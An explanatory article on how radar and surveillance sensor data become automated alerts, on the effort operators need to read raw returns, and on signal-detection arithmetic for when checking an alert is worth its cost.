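# Raw sensor data and automated alerts: what checking costs radar and surveillance operators

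## What is raw sensor data, and what does an automated alert replace?

Raw data in surveillance work is sensor output, such as echoes on a radar screen or unmarked video from a camera, in which software has not yet separated targets from everything else. An automated alert is a message from software that it has detected a condition needing attention, such as an aircraft where none should be. Many air defence centres, warships and coastal stations have both. An operator can act on the alert alone or first cross-check it, which means comparing it with the raw data or another source. A cross-check takes time and effort and delays other work. Its usefulness depends on how much of the sensor's output the software discarded before issuing the alert.

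### From echo to alert

A surveillance radar sends short pulses of radio energy from a turning antenna. The delay before an echo returns gives the range of whatever reflected the pulse, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. The receiver converts the returning energy into radar video, which consists of samples of echo strength at each range. Cambridge Pixel's *Understanding Radar Video, Plots and Tracks* notes that the receiver may already have processed the signal, so even radar video may not be completely raw.

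Some of that early processing sorts echoes by speed. A moving object slightly shifts the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect), and filters use the shift to remove returns from hills, buildings and anything else that stands still. Controllers can also set a minimum speed. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a US think tank, describes such settings on the radars that watch US borders, where they keep cars, birds and weather off the screen. Whoever sets the minimum decides in advance that anything slower does not matter, so the setting can hide a slow balloon along with the birds.

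The remaining signal goes to a screen. On a plan position indicator (PPI), the radar is at the centre and each echo glows at its range and bearing. The operator decides which echoes are aircraft or ships and which are clutter, the unwanted echoes from sea, land, weather or birds. For a radar operator this picture is the raw data, though it also loses information. Emch and Kirkland's *Search Radar Automation*, a history of the US Navy's automatic tracking system, describes a radar that measures height with a stack of narrow beams. The PPI can't show height, so it combines the returns from all the beams into one flat picture. In one example, echoes from rain, land and sea hide all four aircraft on the screen, though only one is actually inside the clutter.

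Threshold detection takes over the operator's first judgement, which is whether anything is there at all. Clark (2000), in *Early Advances in Radar Technology for Aircraft Detection*, describes an early US Air Force method in which a circuit divides the range into short intervals and records each return as a one if it exceeds a set strength and a zero if it does not. A dozen or more pulses come back while the beam sweeps across a target, and the circuit counts the ones. If it requires eight ones out of sixteen, a target whose echo crosses the threshold on 62.5% of pulses produces a detection about 90% of the time, while noise that crosses on 8% of pulses produces one about once in 100,000 tries. Counting therefore increases the difference between target and noise from about eightfold to about 90,000-fold.

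This counting approximated what a person does at a PPI, according to Purdy, Blankenship and colleagues (2000) in *Radar Signal Processing*, and it became the standard method for long-range ground radars. For each detection, the equipment sent a single digital word down a telephone line, containing range, bearing and strength. It sent nothing else, so the message contained no trace of a faint smudge that a person might have kept an eye on, or of how the echoes around it looked.

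A fixed threshold works only where the background is roughly uniform, which it seldom is at sea or near a coast. Emch and Kirkland report that when the Navy tried one aboard the carrier USS Oriskany, clutter flooded the ship's computer with false targets. Clark describes a crude remedy used by air defence engineers, who cut any area that produced too many false targets out of the map and lost radar coverage there. In 1965 Alexander Kossiakoff, of the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a threshold that follows the local clutter. His circuit compared the signal in each small cell of range with the signals in the cells just before and after it, and passed on only signals that stood out. TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar* observes that an operator's eye adapts to changing noise by itself, so people had already been making this adjustment without trying.

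Engineers call the general method constant false-alarm rate detection. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) explains that it is somewhat less sensitive than an ideal rule, but simpler, and that it works without knowing in advance how strong the target's echo will be. The method ideally keeps the rate of false alarms constant, but it does not do the same for the rate of successful detections. In a squall the threshold rises, so the radar may miss an aircraft that it would have detected over calm water. On a screen that displays only detections, an empty patch of storm looks the same as an empty patch of clear sky.

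A single detection is weak evidence of a target. In *Terrier/Tartar*, Bath, an APL engineer who worked on the Navy's AN/SYS-1 system, writes that there are about a million detection opportunities per second, so false detections appear on every turn of the antenna. Confirming a target usually takes three or four detections along a plausible path. The software therefore builds a track, a running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. It first compares each detection's strength and width with what the local clutter tends to produce. It then groups detections from successive scans and considers how many there are, how easily clutter could have caused them and whether a real target could have flown that path.

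Bath presents all this as a copy of the operator's own method of mentally matching successive blips and learning where the clutter lies. The software takes over the judgement that a set of blips is one object moving in a particular direction. Detections that fit no track drop out, and so do alternative ways of grouping the blips. SYS-1 did not examine every possible grouping, because that would have taken too much computing power. It also tightened its criteria wherever too many new tracks were forming, until the number fell to a reasonable level, so whether an echo became a track depended partly on how many others were forming nearby.

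SYS-1 graded its tracks as tentative, assumed or firm, and normally reported only firm ones to the ship's command system. The designers made an exception for tentative tracks that might be low-flying missiles, accepting more false tracks to save time.

The next step is identification, because a track shows how an object moves but not whose it is. Civil and friendly aircraft can carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, which software can use to label them. A hostile aircraft does not answer. People took part in identification in SAGE, the computer network built to defend North America against Soviet bombers. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes how operators asked the computer about an object on the screen and used a light gun to assign it an identification number. When software assigns the label alone, the operator may see the same label whether the evidence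 for it was strong or weak.

The alert is the last step in the chain, and it can carry very little information. *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes one of the first. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line was a string of radar stations across Arctic North America, in operation from 1957. In the original alarm equipment, the radar's output moved a needle on a meter, and a bell rang when the needle touched a second one set at the threshold. The bell came with no track or identification. According to a sidebar in Clark, the crew could do other jobs around the station until it rang, and were then supposed to go to the radar display and judge for themselves what was coming. The alert replaced watching the display, but the designers still expected a person to look at the echoes.

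Camera and satellite surveillance use the same chain, with pixels in place of echoes. A first stage picks out candidate objects, later stages follow or label them, and an alert or a marked image reaches the analyst. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) write in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that the first stage is meant to eliminate most of the sensor data. In *Flight-tests autonomous multi-target, multi-user tracking capability*, Parry (2011) describes a US Naval Research Laboratory project in which software found moving objects and showed analysts close-up images of them. The incoming data would otherwise have overwhelmed the analysts.

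### Why ships and air defence centres automated

In the manual system, operators read positions off their screens and passed them on by voice, and others plotted them by hand. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a manual for a later air defence system, describes this as plainly inadequate for the air defence of the United States by 1950. SAGE needed radar data in a form that a telephone line could carry and a computer could use. On the DEW Line, the reason to automate was staffing. Planners wanted ten people at each Arctic station, presumably including cooks and mechanics, while an ordinary radar station of the time had ten to fifteen operators at its screens and several hundred people in all.

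The Navy's problem was the number of targets, since one operator could follow only about six aircraft at once. Emch and Kirkland recall that most officers in ships' combat information centres believed their operators were tracking everything of interest. To check, an APL team recorded the radar video aboard the USS Mahan in the Gulf of Tonkin and replayed it slowly, scan by scan. The replays showed many clear tracks, which matched the tracks held by the ship's own system extremely poorly. Operators had become confused when tracks crossed or faded, and had missed many targets near clutter.

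It is unfair to compare an operator working live with a slow replay of the tapes. But APL also ran the tapes through an early version of its automatic system, which found and held the great majority of the tracks. The raw data contained aircraft that the people watching it had missed.

In sea trials on the USS Somers in 1973, the automatic system cut the time needed to hand a target to the ship's fire control from minutes to seconds. On the USS Towers in 1978, it at first produced too many false tracks, and the engineers had to change the program. The Navy's own test organisation then ran 26 days of tests, with more than 300 flights by test aircraft, and barred the developers from any contact with the ship. It concluded that the system was a significant improvement over manual tracking. Nearly all of this history comes from APL engineers writing about their own product, so the Navy's trial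 is the strongest evidence.

The DEW Line record is more mixed. In a rough comparison, Naka and Ward found the alarm circuit and a person watching a PPI screen about equally good. The two mostly caught the same signals, but sometimes a blip appeared without an alarm and sometimes an alarm sounded without a blip. If that result is typical, checking the screen can catch some signals the alarm misses, even when the alarm is as good as the observer overall. The crews disliked the equipment. Birds and bush pilots set off many false alarms on one type of radar, which the operators of the line phased out after a few years. On another type, the alarms were eventually switched off, most likely because the radar was hard to keep in tune.

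### How often is an alert right?

In the case of the bush pilots, the radar had detected a real aircraft, and the alarm was false only because the aircraft was not a bomber. Operators therefore need to define the event an alert is meant to signal before they can measure its accuracy. The hit rate is then the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system evaluates.

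Lowering the threshold lets through weaker echoes but also more noise, while raising it cuts the noise but loses some real targets. On the DEW Line, each radar made 1,728,000 decisions a day (100 bearings × 6 range intervals × 2 antenna turns a minute × 1,440 minutes). The designers wanted one false alarm a day, which allowed a false-alarm probability of about six in ten million per decision. At that setting, an echo had to be about twenty times as strong as the noise to be detected on 90% of scans. Ordinary air defence stations accepted one false alarm per antenna turn, or one every ten seconds, which comes to 8,640 a day. That rate was workable because someone was already watching the screen and could use the next few scans to check whether an echo was real. False alarms have to be much rarer when each one calls a mechanic away from a generator.

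The same trade-off came up after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America in early 2023. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, lowered its filter to catch slower and smaller objects. Lieutenant-General Pelletier of NORAD told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the change had probably led NORAD to detect more objects in the following weeks. He said it also risked more false contacts from birds or even dust.

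An operator who has just received an alert needs a different number from either of these rates. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct. With hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

PPV = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

NPV = (1 − f)(1 − b) / ((1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − h)b)

Suppose a system has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and one case in 1,000 is a real event. In a million cases, there are 1,000 real events, and 990 of them trigger an alert. The other 999,000 cases are non-events, and 1% of those, or 9,990, also trigger an alert. Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts, about 9%, are correct. The system issues about ten false alerts for every true one because non-events are so much more common than real events.

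Such an alert is still useful, because it raises the chance of a real event from 0.1% to 9%. The effect of changing the threshold depends on how far apart signal and noise are. Suppose the sensor's readings follow a bell curve when nothing is there, and the same curve shifted up by 4.65 standard deviations when the event is real. The table below uses this assumption to show the results of different thresholds, again for a million cases with 1,000 real events. The second row matches the system just described.

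| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Events missed | False alerts | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 49,950 | 2.0% | 99.9999% |
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 9.0% | 99.999% |
| 94.1% | 0.1% | 59 | 999 | 48.5% | 99.994% |
| 82.5% | 0.01% | 175 | 100 | 89.2% | 99.98% |

For about nine in ten alerts to be correct, the owner of this system has to accept that it will miss 175 of the 1,000 real events. The NPV hardly changes, but that isn't very reassuring, because with a base rate of one in 1,000, a system that never issued an alert would have an NPV of 99.9%.

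Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use four terms for how operators respond to these odds. Compliance is acting as an alert suggests, and PPV measures how often that is right. Reliance is staying passive while the system is silent, and NPV measures how often that is right. Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Because the last two definitions depend on what is warranted, acting on an unchecked alert does not by itself show bias. To judge whether the operator was biased, an observer would need to know the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the base rate, and how much time and effort a cross-check would have taken.

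## Why does reading raw radar returns take so much effort?

An operator can read an alert in a second or two because software has already interpreted the radar returns. When starting from the raw returns, the operator has to interpret them by eye and from memory, which means searching the screen, separating the echo from clutter, remembering where it was on the last sweep, estimating its course and speed, and deciding what it is. The operator also has to choose the receiver settings, which determine which echoes appear on the screen.

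People went on doing part of this work by eye long after computers arrived. *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau, 1995) describes a centre in North Bay, Ontario, that identified every aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Identification still began with an operator spotting the aircraft on a console, from radar or transponder data.

### Finding the echo

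Searching a screen is slow because the eye picks up faint contrast well only near the centre of gaze. *Models for Radar Displays* (Rivers, 1971) gives a formula in which an echo θ degrees from that centre needs e^(0.202θ) times the contrast of one at the centre. If an operator sits 12 inches from a five-inch screen and looks at the middle, an echo at the edge is 11.4 degrees away and needs ten times the contrast to be visible, so the operator has to keep looking around the screen. An alert needs much less searching, because it usually appears in a set place or comes with a sound.

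In the 1940s, two researchers built models of how strong an echo must be before an operator can see it at all. Haeff (1946) studied the A-scope, a display that draws a single line across the screen and shows an echo as a bump. The bump's position gives the range and its height gives the strength. Payne-Scott (1948), at Australia's national research council, studied the PPI. Rivers revised both models for the US Navy. His version for the PPI is:

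P_min / P_n = C × G_band × G_trans × G_exc × G_rep × G_contr

P_min is the power of the weakest echo that an operator detects half the time, and P_n is the average power of the receiver's own noise. A higher ratio means that echoes are harder to see. The other terms are:

- C, a constant that Rivers set at 5.2 to fit Payne-Scott's measurements
- G_band, for how well the receiver's bandwidth suits the radar pulse
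- G_trans, for how the receiver and the screen turn signal strength into brightness
- G_exc, for the size of the echo compared with the spot of light that draws it
- G_rep, for the averaging of repeated pulses
- G_contr, for the eye's sensitivity to contrast

Averaging helps because noise changes from pulse to pulse while the echo stays in the same place. In one set of Payne-Scott's measurements, raising the pulse rate a hundredfold, from 40 to 4,000 a second, let observers see echoes one-tenth as strong, so the benefit grew with the square root of the number of pulses. The model's predictions are within a factor of about 2.2 of all the measurements Rivers compared them with.

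His A-scope model also has a term for the number of places where an echo might appear. When there are only a few, the predicted power needed to recognise an echo falls by up to half. This suggests that an alert can make the raw data easier to read, because an operator who knows where to look can recognise a weaker echo.

Even then, an operator may miss an echo on a single look. If the probability of seeing it on each look is P, and the looks are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in M looks is 1 − (1 − P)^M. With P at 50%, four looks give a 94% chance. On a radar that turns six times a minute, four looks take about 40 seconds. Rivers tentatively adopted this rule for looks more than about ten seconds apart, relying on an experiment with sounds because he had no equivalent radar experiment.

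The same calculation applies to an operator trying to rule out an alert. After four empty sweeps, the operator would still have a 6% chance of having missed a real echo of that strength. Wylie, Dick and Mackie point out in *Toward a Methodology for Man-Machine Function Allocation* (1975) that in an ordinary search the operator can keep looking and never has to declare a patch of screen empty. A search that follows an alert has to end in a yes or a no, so the operator also has to decide when to stop.

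These models describe good conditions, with a steady echo, no clutter, enough time to search and an operator who is neither tired nor distracted. Rivers expected real operators to generally do worse.

Sea clutter makes the task much harder. It can produce bright spikes that look like small boats, which Rivers attributes to spikes lasting longer than the beam takes to pass over them. Every pulse in a sweep then records the same spike, so averaging the pulses does not remove it. He tested this on a stretch of ocean with many small boats, where operators searched for targets on a PPI and then used an A-scope to measure each one they found. They found about 25 targets, all with peak strengths at least about ten times that of a typical spike, and missed boats with weaker returns.

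Changing the receiver's gain, or amplification, doesn't solve the problem. When Rivers photographed sea clutter at different settings, noise appeared all over the display at the highest gain, and only strong targets appeared at the lowest. A setting that suits one patch of sea may hide a boat in another. Wylie and colleagues write that most large surveillance systems have many such modes and settings, and that operators often find it hard to choose them well. Operators who only read alerts don't need to adjust these settings.

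### Following many aircraft at once

An operator needs several sweeps to work out where an aircraft is going, because a single sweep shows only its position. On a display with a 200-mile range, an aircraft flying at 400 knots moves only about a mile between sweeps ten seconds apart. The operator has to remember each aircraft's earlier positions or mark them on the screen.

Lefford and Taubman (1950), in *Preliminary Studies of Detection Time and Other Factors Involved in AEW Performance*, measured how this work grows with the number of aircraft. They put four experienced naval officers in a mock-up of an early-warning aircraft and showed them up to 15 simulated targets over half an hour. The officers had to call out each new target as soon as they saw it, and report range, bearing, course and speed as often as they could, using only the range rings and angle marks on the screen. Each officer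 did the task four times, with the pattern rotated 90 degrees each time so that it looked different.

The officers took an average of six seconds to report a new target on an empty screen. They took about eight seconds when four targets were already there and 81 seconds when there were 14, though the last figure is the least certain, with a standard error of about 26 seconds. The researchers concluded that an operator who had to report new targets within a minute could handle no more than 11 on the screen. Above ten, the officers also began to mix up which target was which.

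The operators made about 11 reports a minute, counting each range or bearing as one report. They usually gave two pieces of information together, so 11 reports covered five or six aircraft, which is close to the Navy's estimate that one operator could follow about six. With eight targets, the operators could no longer report on each one every minute.

Adding targets did not make the officers less accurate about position. Their median error was about 1.8 degrees in bearing and 2.5 miles in range, but they underestimated speed by 130 knots on average and were sometimes wrong by 350. An operator can read a position straight off the screen, but has to work out speed from two positions and the time between them. If each position is off by a couple of miles, the mile that an aircraft covers between sweeps is too small to measure. Lefford and Taubman thought that training might improve the estimates.

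In a follow-up, *Functional Relationship of Time Density to the Detection of Discrete Radar Target*, Sinaiko, Lefford and Taubman (1951) gave six officers more kinds of event to notice. Targets could appear, fade, reappear, turn, or show a signal identifying them as friendly. The rate rose from one event a minute to five over a 25-minute run. The table shows the share of events the officers reported within a minute, at the first four rates.

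| Event | 1 a minute | 2 a minute | 3 a minute | 4 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target | 100% | 97% | 84% | 50% |
| Target fades | 83% | 50% | 37% | 18% |
| Target reappears | no data | 100% | 51% | 28% |
| Friendly signal | 85% | 46% | 40% | 36% |
| Target turns | 16% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A new target is the easiest event to notice because an echo appears where there was none before. To notice a fade, the operator has to remember that an echo should be there. A turn becomes clear only over several sweeps, as the operator compares the latest position with earlier ones. At the lowest event rate, the officers reported 75% of turns within three minutes. Tracking software can issue an alert about a turn or a fade while the operator is looking elsewhere.

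Both studies were small, and the number of targets rose during each run, so fatigue may have caused some of the decline. In the follow-up, the event rate also rose. Sinaiko and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of fatigue, the number of targets and the event rate, but argued that events and targets also increase together in real operations. The simulated targets stood out clearly from the background, so the officers may have found them more easily than they would have found real echoes in clutter.

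In *Target Tracking by PPI Display or by Automatic Computer*, Gérardin (1964) found that a computer tracked targets more precisely than a person did. The person coped well with confused situations and slowed down gradually when overloaded, while the computer's performance fell abruptly once it reached capacity.

Identifying a target adds another kind of work, because the operator has to compare it with what they know about many possible targets. Wylie and colleagues rated surveillance tasks from 1 (clearly suited to a machine) to 9 (almost certainly needing a person). They gave a 2 to fixing a target's position, and an 8 to both detecting brief signals and working out which features belong to which target. The ratings were their own judgement and reflect the computers of 1975, when software could take over much of the measuring and calculation but little of the interpretation.

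### Does attention fade during a watch?

During the Second World War, radar operators seemed to miss more targets the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

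The clock test left out most of what a radar operator does. Subjects had only one thing to watch, with no clutter to sort through and no tracks to remember. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, cite Elliott's 1960 objection that close simulations of radar and asdic, an early form of sonar, had never produced a decline like Mackworth's. According to Elliott, performance sometimes worsened slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it did not worsen at all.

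Later experiments partly support him. Thackray and colleagues had 48 students watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on the screen. The students had to respond when the altitude on an aircraft's label changed to 999. They missed only one of 1,920 changes. Their average response took 2.5 seconds with four aircraft, 3.7 seconds with eight and 7.6 seconds with 16, and only the group with 16 slowed down as the session went on. That group's fastest responses did not change significantly, but its slowest rose from an average of 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 in the last. The researchers took this as a sign that attention lapsed now and then. Some students closed their eyes, but only for 2.4 seconds on average, too short to explain the delays.

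Other studies found effects of different sizes. Adams and colleagues, whose work Thackray and colleagues review, showed people 6 or 36 symbols and found that responses slowed by only about a second over three hours. Howell and colleagues used up to 32 symbols and found that when changes were rare, the average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. The slowing disappeared when changes came about twice as often. One explanation is that people look less carefully when they seldom find anything. Experience does not seem to remove the effect. In a similar test, air traffic controllers responded faster and missed less than other people, but both groups slowed down after about 90 minutes.

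None of these later displays showed raw returns. Their symbols were bright and clear, and in the study by Thackray and colleagues each change stayed on the screen for up to a minute. *The Watching*, a review of research on vigilance, reports that detection declines most over a watch when signals are brief, rare, weak and simple. A faint echo from a lone aircraft can easily be brief, rare and weak. Operators watching for such echoes may therefore decline more than these experiments suggest, though Elliott's simulations are evidence against a large decline. Modern monitoring also often requires people to interpret what they have detected, according to *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, and Mackworth's test did not measure this.

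### Doing two jobs at once

Operators usually have more than one task. In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* (2023), Fox, Stephenson and colleagues tested 29 volunteers on a simplified version of a warship's radar display. In one task, they followed two, four or six hostile targets and pressed buttons to mark which quarters of the screen contained them. In the other, they pressed a pedal when a hostile target vanished for a few seconds, as it might under jamming, and again when it reappeared. In half the conditions, the screen also showed hundreds of friendly symbols.

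When the volunteers did both tasks together, their average response to a target vanishing or returning slowed from 702 to 1,080 milliseconds, though their accuracy hardly changed. Marking the quarters slowed much less, from 891 to 971 milliseconds. Everyone did the combined task last, when practice should have made it easier, so the true slowdown may be larger. Volunteers said they had watched groups of targets instead of checking each one. This was enough to know roughly where the targets were, but it made it harder to notice that one had gone.

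The symbols on this display had distinct colours and shapes, so the volunteers did not have to pick echoes out of clutter. They still found it harder to notice an absence when they had something else to do, much as naval officers had missed fading targets in 1951. A fraction of a second would rarely matter on a real watch. But reading raw returns takes far more attention than this task did, and probably interferes more with other work.

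### Why people avoid the effort

One explanation is that mental effort is unpleasant in itself, so people avoid it when they can. Kool and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Each card showed a coloured number, and the colour determined which of two simple judgements to make about the number. In one deck the colour changed often, so people had to keep switching between judgements. Over many choices, they came to prefer the deck that required less switching.

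Gray and colleagues (2006), in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, explain similar behaviour by time alone. They argue that people settle on whatever mix of looking and remembering gets the job done fastest, and that even a fraction of a second can change the mix. In one of their experiments, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks that stayed covered until they chose to look at it. Those who had to wait a second before the pattern appeared looked less often, studied it for longer each time and placed more of the blocks from memory.

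To look at the raw data, a radar operator may have to switch displays, adjust the gain and wait for several sweeps. This delay is much longer than the one in the block experiment, and the operator can avoid it by relying on memory of what such alerts have usually turned out to be. If the delay discourages checking, operators should check more often when a display brings up the right echoes at once. If effort discourages it too, they may still skip the check when the echoes are hard to interpret. The card and block experiments used simple tasks with little at stake, so they can't show how much time and effort each matter on a real watch.

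## When is it reasonable to act on an alert without checking it?

An operator who receives an alert can act on it at once, ignore it, or check the raw data first. Skipping the check is reasonable when checking would do more harm than the mistakes it would prevent. That depends on how often such alerts are correct, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and how much time and attention a check takes from other work.

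### What a check is worth

Let p be the alert's PPV, the probability that it is correct. F is the cost of a needless response, such as sending fighters to meet a flock of birds, and M is the cost of missing a real event. The checking cost, k, covers the operator's time and effort and the work they neglect meanwhile. If a check always reveals the truth, the average costs are:

- (1 − p)F for acting at once, because a share 1 − p of alerts are wrong
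- pM for ignoring the alert, because a share p of alerts are right
- k for checking first, because the operator then always makes the right choice

A check therefore pays only if k is smaller than both (1 − p)F and pM.

If F = 100 and M = 1,000, a missed event is ten times as bad as a needless response. If a check counts as a loss of 5 on the same scale, checking is the best choice for any p between 0.005 and 0.95. Below that range, the alert is so seldom right that it is better to ignore it, and above it, it is better to act at once. If a check counts as a loss of 20, the range shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.80.

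Suppose acting on a false alert does 100 units of harm. If the alert is right 90% of the time, acting without checking does 10 units of harm on average, so a check is worth making if the distraction does 5 units of harm, but not if it does 20. An operator can therefore reasonably check this alert during a quiet hour and act on it unchecked when the screen is full, because looking away then means neglecting more.

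The next table applies the same costs to the four threshold settings worked out earlier for a system whose events occur once in 1,000 cases. The last column shows the most a perfect check could be worth.

| PPV | Cost of acting at once | Cost of ignoring | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| 9.0% | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| 48.5% | 52 | 485 | 52 |
| 89.2% | 11 | 892 | 11 |

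A check is worth most at a PPV of about 9%, where acting on the alert and ignoring it cost nearly the same. A check that costs more than 91 is not worth making at any PPV.

The rule also applies when there is no alert, with 1 − NPV in place of p. At the setting with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about one in 100,000 cases without an alert is a missed event, so checking one such case is worth about 0.01. A look that costs 5 would have to cover about 500 of these cases to be worthwhile. A glance at a radar screen may cover that many, but opening 500 separate camera feeds would cost far more than 5.

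### Where the rule misleads

The operator bears k personally, while pilots, ships' crews and the public bear most of F and M. Suppose an operator counts only a tenth of F and M, weighing them at 10 and 100 instead of 100 and 1,000. At k = 5, checking then seems worthwhile only when p is between 0.05 and 0.5. This operator will act on a 90% reliable alert without checking it, though checking would be better for everyone else. Blame has a similar effect. If commanders punish missed events but overlook needless responses, the operator's own F is close to zero, and acting on every alert is safest for them.

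F and M also vary from case to case. A needless response can range from a wasted flight to a catastrophe, such as the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If F is 10,000 and a check costs 20, checking is worthwhile until the alert is 99.8% reliable. A single policy for all of a system's alerts will therefore be wrong for some of them if the responses differ in how much harm they can do.

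The value of p usually comes from past experience, which may not apply to new conditions. In the last row of the table, the PPV falls from 89% to 45% if real events become ten times rarer, or if bad weather raises the false-alarm rate tenfold. The value of a check then rises from 11 to 55, but the alert itself looks the same. NORAD's change to its filters in 2023 could have had a similar effect.

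Operators also have little evidence for estimating p. An alert that is right 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of being right 30 times in a row, so a run of 30 correct alerts is only moderate evidence that the system does better than that. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), asked students to estimate the reliability of an alarm after 20 minutes' use. The estimates averaged 80% for an alarm that had caught 87.5% of malfunctions and 87% for one that had caught 93.75%. People who underestimate a system may check it more than they need to, while an operator who never checks may not notice a decline in reliability until it does some damage. An occasional check can therefore be worth making even when that one alert wouldn't justify it.

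The alert and the raw display may depend on the same sensor. If an antenna is misaligned, the tracking software and the screen will both put an aircraft in the wrong place, so checking the screen will seem to confirm the alert. The operator will have spent k on the check and learned nothing about that fault, which a second radar or a radio call could reveal. Checking the screen is more useful for catching software errors, such as a track built from sea clutter.

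### When the check can be wrong

The calculation so far assumes a perfect check, but an operator looking for an echo visible on half of all sweeps will still miss it 6% of the time after four sweeps. Suppose that 90% of alerts are correct and the operator dismisses any alert for which no echo appears in four sweeps. Dismissing real events by mistake then loses 0.9 × 0.0625 × 1,000, or about 56 per alert, while avoiding needless responses saves at most 10, so acting at once would be better. The operator would have to watch for seven sweeps, or 70 seconds, before the check saved more than it lost, even if the watching itself caused no loss.

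An operator should also have strong evidence before overruling a reliable alert, and a screen that merely looks empty is seldom strong enough. With these costs, dismissing an alert that is 90% likely to be right makes sense only if the raw data are more than 90 times as likely when nothing is there as when the event is real (0.9 × 1,000 divided by 0.1 × 100).

How often the evidence is strong enough depends on how well the operator can tell real events from noise. Researchers measure this sensitivity as d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If the operator's impressions of how target-like the data are follow two bell curves, as the sensor's readings did in the threshold example, d′ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

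d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a d′ of 2 allows a hit rate of 84% with a false-alarm rate of 16%. The system in the threshold table had a d′ of 4.65.

The operator has to set a cutoff on this scale and treat the event as real above it. When the two mistakes are equally serious, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives the best cutoff as ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ from the midpoint between the two curves. When they are not, the best cutoff is ln((1 − p)F/(pM))/d′. A negative value means the operator should accept weaker evidence than usual. The table below uses this cutoff for an alert with a PPV of 90% and assumes the operator's errors are unrelated to the system's.

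| Operator's d′ | False alerts dismissed | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 81% | 7.3 |
| Perfect | 100% | 10 |

At k = 5, checking is worthwhile for an operator with a d′ of 4 but not for one with a d′ of 3. Training or a clearer display could therefore make checking worthwhile by raising d′, even if each check took just as long.

The same calculation shows that checking the raw data can be worse than acting without looking if the operator ignores the alert as evidence. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 judges the data as if no alert had sounded, and dismisses the alert whenever "nothing there" seems more likely. This operator dismisses 16% of real events, and the average loss is about 144 per alert, compared with 10 for acting without looking. An independent look is valuable, but the operator has to combine the result with the evidence from the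 alert.

### Combining two judgements

A yes-or-no alert hides how strong the software's evidence was. If the software also reports that strength, the operator can weigh it against their own impression. Robert Sorkin and Huanping Dai described the best way to do this in 1994. Each judge contributes an estimate of how strongly the evidence points to a real event, and the estimates are added together, with more weight for the more sensitive judge. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to d′, and the joint sensitivity is:

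d′(joint) = √(d′(human)² + d′(system)²)

If a person has a d′ of 2 and a system has a d′ of 3, their estimates can be combined by multiplying the person's by 2 and the system's by 3, then adding the results. The gap between real events and noise becomes 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. The random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √(2² + 3²), or 3.61. Dividing 13 by 3.61 gives a joint d′ of 3.61, which is better than either alone. Equal weights would give 3.54, so the exact weights hardly matter here.

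The table below compares ways of using this system when half of all cases are real events and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Who or what decides | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 159 |
| A coin toss whenever person and system disagree | 113 |
| System alone | 67 |
| Person making the best use of a yes-or-no alert | 51 |
| Person making the best use of a graded alert | 36 |

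These gains depend heavily on the two judges making independent errors. If their random errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible joint d′ falls from 3.61 to 3.06, and the errors rise from 36 to about 63 per 1,000. At a correlation of two-thirds, the person adds nothing. Someone who reads the same radar returns as the software will probably share some of its errors, because the same noise reaches both. On the DEW Line, the alarm circuit and the person at the screen mostly caught the same signals, which would limit what each could add to the other. A person who also knows the day's flight plans has information that the circuit lacks.

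In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested how close people come to ideal use of an automated aid. In three experiments, 113 people, mostly young adults, judged whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the majority colour made up only 52% of the dots on average. On some trials, an automated aid first gave an answer, which was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, it also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. The participants knew how reliable the aid was, could overrule it, and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

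These participants and their aid happened to have almost the same sensitivities as the pair in the table. The participants made about 150 to 160 errors per 1,000 trials without the aid and about 95 to 100 with it. The aid alone would have made only 67. The aided participants' d′ was 1.0 below that of the best possible combination of person and aid, and 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving each decision to whichever of the two was more sensitive.

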